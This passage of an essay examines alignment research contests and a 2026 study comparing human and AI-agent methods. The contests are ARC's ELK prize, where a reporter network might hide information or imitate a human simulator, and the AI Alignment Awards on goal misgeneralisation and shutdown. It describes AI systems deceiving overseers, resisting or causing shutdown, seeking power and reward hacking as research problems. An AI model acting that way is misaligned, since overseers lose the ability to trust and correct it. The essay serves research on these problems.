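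Suppose one network, the "predictor", forecasts what the cameras will show, and its internal activity reflects the theft even when the video doesn't. Developers train a second network, the "reporter", to read that activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. A reporter that accurately translates the predictor's internal activity, which ARC calls a direct translator, will get all of those cases right. So will one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe, which ARC calls a human simulator. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, which is when an accurate answer matters most.

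Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the translator. They could read a long technical report by Christiano and two colleagues, and the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of a possible world that had defeated earlier proposals. One was that honest translation takes far more computation than simulating a person. Another was that nothing anyone does after the tampering will reveal it. A proposal had to survive all nine to win, but it could still win if ARC then defeated it with a new objection. Winners had therefore mastered a focused part of the canon, including the known ways that proposals fail.

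Even so, reading the report didn't always prevent duplication. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant who could cite page 34 of the report describes sending ARC two short ideas. ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered both.

### Sixteen winners with one idea

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 ARC had also offered for a strategy it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

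The judges grouped the proposals by the objections that defeated them, and 17 groups cover about 90 per cent of the proposals. ARC lists the winners under six of the strategies. The list has 29 entries, some of them for teams.

| Strategy | Winning entries |
|---|---|
| Reward the reporter if its answers help another AI system | 16 |
| Penalise the reporter for using too much of the predictor's activity | 6 |
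| Train a series of reporters for more and more powerful predictors | 3 |
| Compress the predictor's activity before the reporter reads it | 2 |
| Require the reporter's answers to change smoothly as the world changes | 1 |
| Use the reporter to make "what if" changes inside the predictor | 1 |

Sixteen of the 29 entries, or 55 per cent, shared one idea. In the most common version, the reporter is rewarded if its answers help a third network reconstruct the predictor's activity. A human simulator reports only what people would conclude from the video, so its answers should help less. ARC objected that a reporter could hide information in how it phrases an answer, or in answers that people can't check, such as those about the far side of the moon. Entries vulnerable to the simple version of this objection received only an honourable mention. The prizewinners had blocked it, for example by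 allowing only a few possible answers to each question.

ARC had already considered most of the general approaches in the proposals, though some perspectives and tricks were new to it. It wrote that "we underestimated how much convergence there would be". ARC's report may have caused some of the convergence. It discussed one way of penalising a reporter for looking at the wrong parts of the predictor, and the six entries in the second row proposed other ways of using the same idea.

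ARC published the winners' names but not their backgrounds, so its results don't show how often outsiders won. Some winners were clearly insiders. Abram Demski had co-written "Embedded Agency", and Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, who entered as a team, worked on AI safety at DeepMind. Others had trained in other fields: Adam Jermyn in astrophysics, Derek Shiller in philosophy and Sam Marks in mathematics. Marks received $20,000, the largest award listed in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, and was the only winner named for the smoothness strategy. ARC points out that an earlier alignment paper had discussed a similar intuition, so his mathematical training may not explain the idea.

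### The AI Alignment Awards

The second contest, the AI Alignment Awards, was open to anyone and offered up to $100,000. According to *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, it covered two problems, each based on a paper. One was goal misgeneralisation, which Lauro Langosco and colleagues had described in 2021. It occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem from "Corrigibility".

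*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) reports 118 entries and seven main prizes totaling $61,000. Langosco was one of the first-round judges, and Nate Soares commented on two of the winning entries. So people who wrote the papers that defined the problems also helped decide what counted as progress on them.

The judges sometimes rewarded an entrant's understanding of the problem more than the promise of the solution. Thane Ruthenis, who had also won an ELK prize, received $11,000 for a mathematical account of how a system comes to pursue something correlated with its intended goal. John Wentworth, one of the judges, praised his "unusually strong grasp" of the issue but didn't think the proposal was particularly promising.

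Wentworth called another winning idea "novel-to-me". Paul de Font-Reaulx had proposed that an AI system could predict people's preferences better if it understood that they value some things only as a means to others. A commenter then pointed to two papers by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham on representing values in this way. An expert on the alignment canon can recognise an old idea from alignment, but may not recognise one from another field. De Font-Reaulx wanted to connect his work better with the alignment literature.

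Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for showing that two reasonable requirements for an agent conflict. The first is that, between actions with the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher average score. The second is that it should prefer an action that scores higher both if shutdown happens and if it doesn't. An agent that violated the second requirement might give up some of its score just to change the chance of shutdown. These invented numbers show the conflict:

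| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first requirement implies that the agent prefers A to B and C to D, and the second implies that it prefers B to C and D to A. These preferences are circular, so the agent can't choose consistently. Soares expected the result to help analyse proposals, since anyone with a solution to the shutdown problem has to explain which requirement it gives up. A reader can check the argument in a few minutes without knowing any other alignment literature, but Snyder needed to know which requirements alignment researchers cared about.

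### Thornley and incomplete preferences

The largest prize, $16,000, went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose entry shows how an outsider can use the canon. He took the shutdown problem from "Corrigibility", which found that the problem is hard for agents that maximise expected utility. He then proved two theorems showing that it is also hard for agents that meet weaker conditions. Roughly, the more useful such an agent is, the more situations there are in which it tries to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button.

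Thornley next went through the theorems' assumptions one by one to see which a designer could drop. He chose completeness, the assumption that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a "preferential gap", meaning it has no preference between two options and still has none after one of them improves slightly.

Suppose an agent can earn five coins whether it shuts down at noon or at one o'clock. If it is exactly indifferent between the two, one extra coin for the later shutdown gives it a reason to delay the button press. If it has a preferential gap, it still prefers neither time after the coin is added, so it has no reason to interfere. Thornley wanted designers to train such gaps between every pair of shutdown times by putting the agent in the same situation repeatedly and rewarding it for choosing different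 shutdown times about equally often.

The idea of a gap came from population ethics, a subject Thornley had worked on, where philosophers had long used incomplete rankings for outcomes that are hard to compare. His entry therefore combined a problem from the alignment canon with a tool from another field. In citation studies, papers that make this kind of combination tend to be cited more.

Thornley acknowledged that his training method was speculative and that an agent might lose the gaps in its preferences as it became more capable. Soares called the entry "a great start" but wanted more on what happens to an agent that violates the standard axioms of rational choice. In "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can often do better by committing in advance to a way of filling the gaps. It would then behave like an ordinary utility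 maximiser, and the protection the gaps provided might disappear.

Ryan Carey questioned the goal itself in a reply to Akash's announcement of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. He cited a paper arguing that corrigibility isn't quite what a safety guarantee requires, and he recommended aiming for "shutdown instructability", which includes obeying an instruction to shut down. If he is right, the contest set its shutdown entrants a slightly wrong goal, and reading "Corrigibility" more carefully wouldn't have helped them notice.

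Thornley later tested part of his proposal with colleagues, in "Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice" (2024). The simple agents they trained in small grid worlds learned to vary when they shut down while still collecting coins effectively. Nobody has shown that the method works for a highly capable system. Still, Thornley found the assumption he wanted to drop by studying work that relied on it. This is evidence that reading work closely can help someone depart from its framing, though we can't tell from a single prizewinner how often that happens.

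### Do beginners start with the same few ideas?

In September 2022, nearly seven months after ARC's contest closed, Wentworth complained of similar convergence among newcomers in general in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*. He guessed that about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. He thought people who know less about the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left.

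This matters to Wentworth because funders can't reliably tell which newcomers will succeed, so they need to back many different ideas. Suppose 20 newcomers each have a different idea with an independent 5 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 64 per cent. If 15 of them share the same idea, there are only six different ideas, and the chance falls to 26 per cent.

The ELK results support him on convergence, since two strategies account for 22 of the 29 winning entries. They are weaker evidence about beginners, because several winners were experienced researchers and the entries weren't necessarily anyone's first idea. The judges also grouped proposals by their flaws, which can make proposals look more alike than they would to the people who wrote them.

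The shared ideas had some merit, since ARC gave prizes only to proposals that survived every objection it had listed. Wentworth's examples of bad ideas include training an AI to interpret another AI's internals, which is close to what ARC was asking for. Experienced researchers may therefore agree that newcomers repeat one another but disagree about which repeated ideas are worth pursuing.

One group of entries does match his description. ARC says many proposals used AI assistants to help people judge the reporter's answers, an approach the report had already discussed. Those entrants hadn't read that part, hadn't understood the report's objection, or didn't accept it.

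We can't tell from the contest whether the entrants converged because the shared idea was obvious or because they had all read the same report. The design experiments make the second explanation plausible, since people who see the same example tend to produce similar ideas. To find out, ARC would have had to give some entrants the problem without the failed strategies.

### Twenty-eight researchers and teams of AI agents

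*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared ideas from experienced researchers with methods that AI agents had developed. Its original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made a broader claim. Earlier that year, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that AI agents outperformed people on one problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

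Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that existing tests can measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

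For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small language model, tested them and saw one another's results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

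A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of three to five such shares, so uneven progress lowers it. With shares of 0.64, 0.27 and 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.31 but the geometric mean is 0.12. A method scores zero overall if it brings no improvement on just one of the tests. A method was disqualified if the retrained model did clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

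The human ideas came from 28 people who were neither outsiders nor novices. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. They could use AI to find papers and help with writing, but the ideas had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them with the same tests.

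The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven alignment failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people closed 20 per cent, though its appendix gives 82 per cent for the agents.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck in the scoring pushed it up. The number of attempts alone could explain much of the result. If people and agents drew their ideas from the same distribution, and each failure got about four human attempts and 150 agent attempts, an agent would have the best attempt on any given failure 97 per cent of the time. Agents would win on all seven failures 83 per cent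 of the time.

The deception entries suggest that revision mattered more than originality. The best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure, and they differed mainly in refinements. Chen and colleagues also found that 30 runs started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

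### What the agents had read

Chen and colleagues gave the research agents prior literature in all of the main runs. Four other AI agents first surveyed published methods and wrote instructions for reproducing them, and the research agents could consult this survey throughout. The team removed the survey only in a small side experiment on sycophancy, with one run per condition.

| Survey | Web access | Agents see one another's results | Gap closed |
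|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

Without web access, agents with the survey did nearly nine points better than agents without it. But agents with both the survey and web access did six points worse than those with the survey alone, and there is no obvious reason for web access to hurt. Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same condition vary by more than the gaps in the table, so the benefit of the survey may be due to chance.

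The agents also converged, much as ARC's entrants had. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from the literature. Giving five agents five different human ideas increased the variety of methods only briefly. In an experiment on jailbreaks, these teams began with the equivalent of about 3.7 equally popular families of methods, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one human idea. By the second half of the runs, both figures had fallen to about 1.3. The agents could see which methods scored best, so some of this convergence was sensible, as it was for the programmers in the open TopCoder group.

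Requiring novelty was more effective. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal it didn't find surprising enough. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The new methods did at least as well on the main tests. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, the novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. The agents had the same literature as before, so access to it hadn't stopped them from finding unusual methods that worked. This resembles the chess experiments, in which players found a better solution once the familiar one was unavailable.

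A language model is an imperfect stand-in for a well-read person, though. Claude Opus 4.8 presumably learned from many alignment papers during training, so it isn't a newcomer even without the survey. It can also try 150 methods in two days, which may make up for any fixation that reading causes, while a person could spend a year on one mistaken framing.

The agents also had no reason to question the problem, because Chen and colleagues had already chosen the tests. They contrast their ten failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on such tasks could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. An agent that had absorbed a mistaken assumption from the canon could make such errors, and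 reviewers who had learned from the same texts might well share the assumption.
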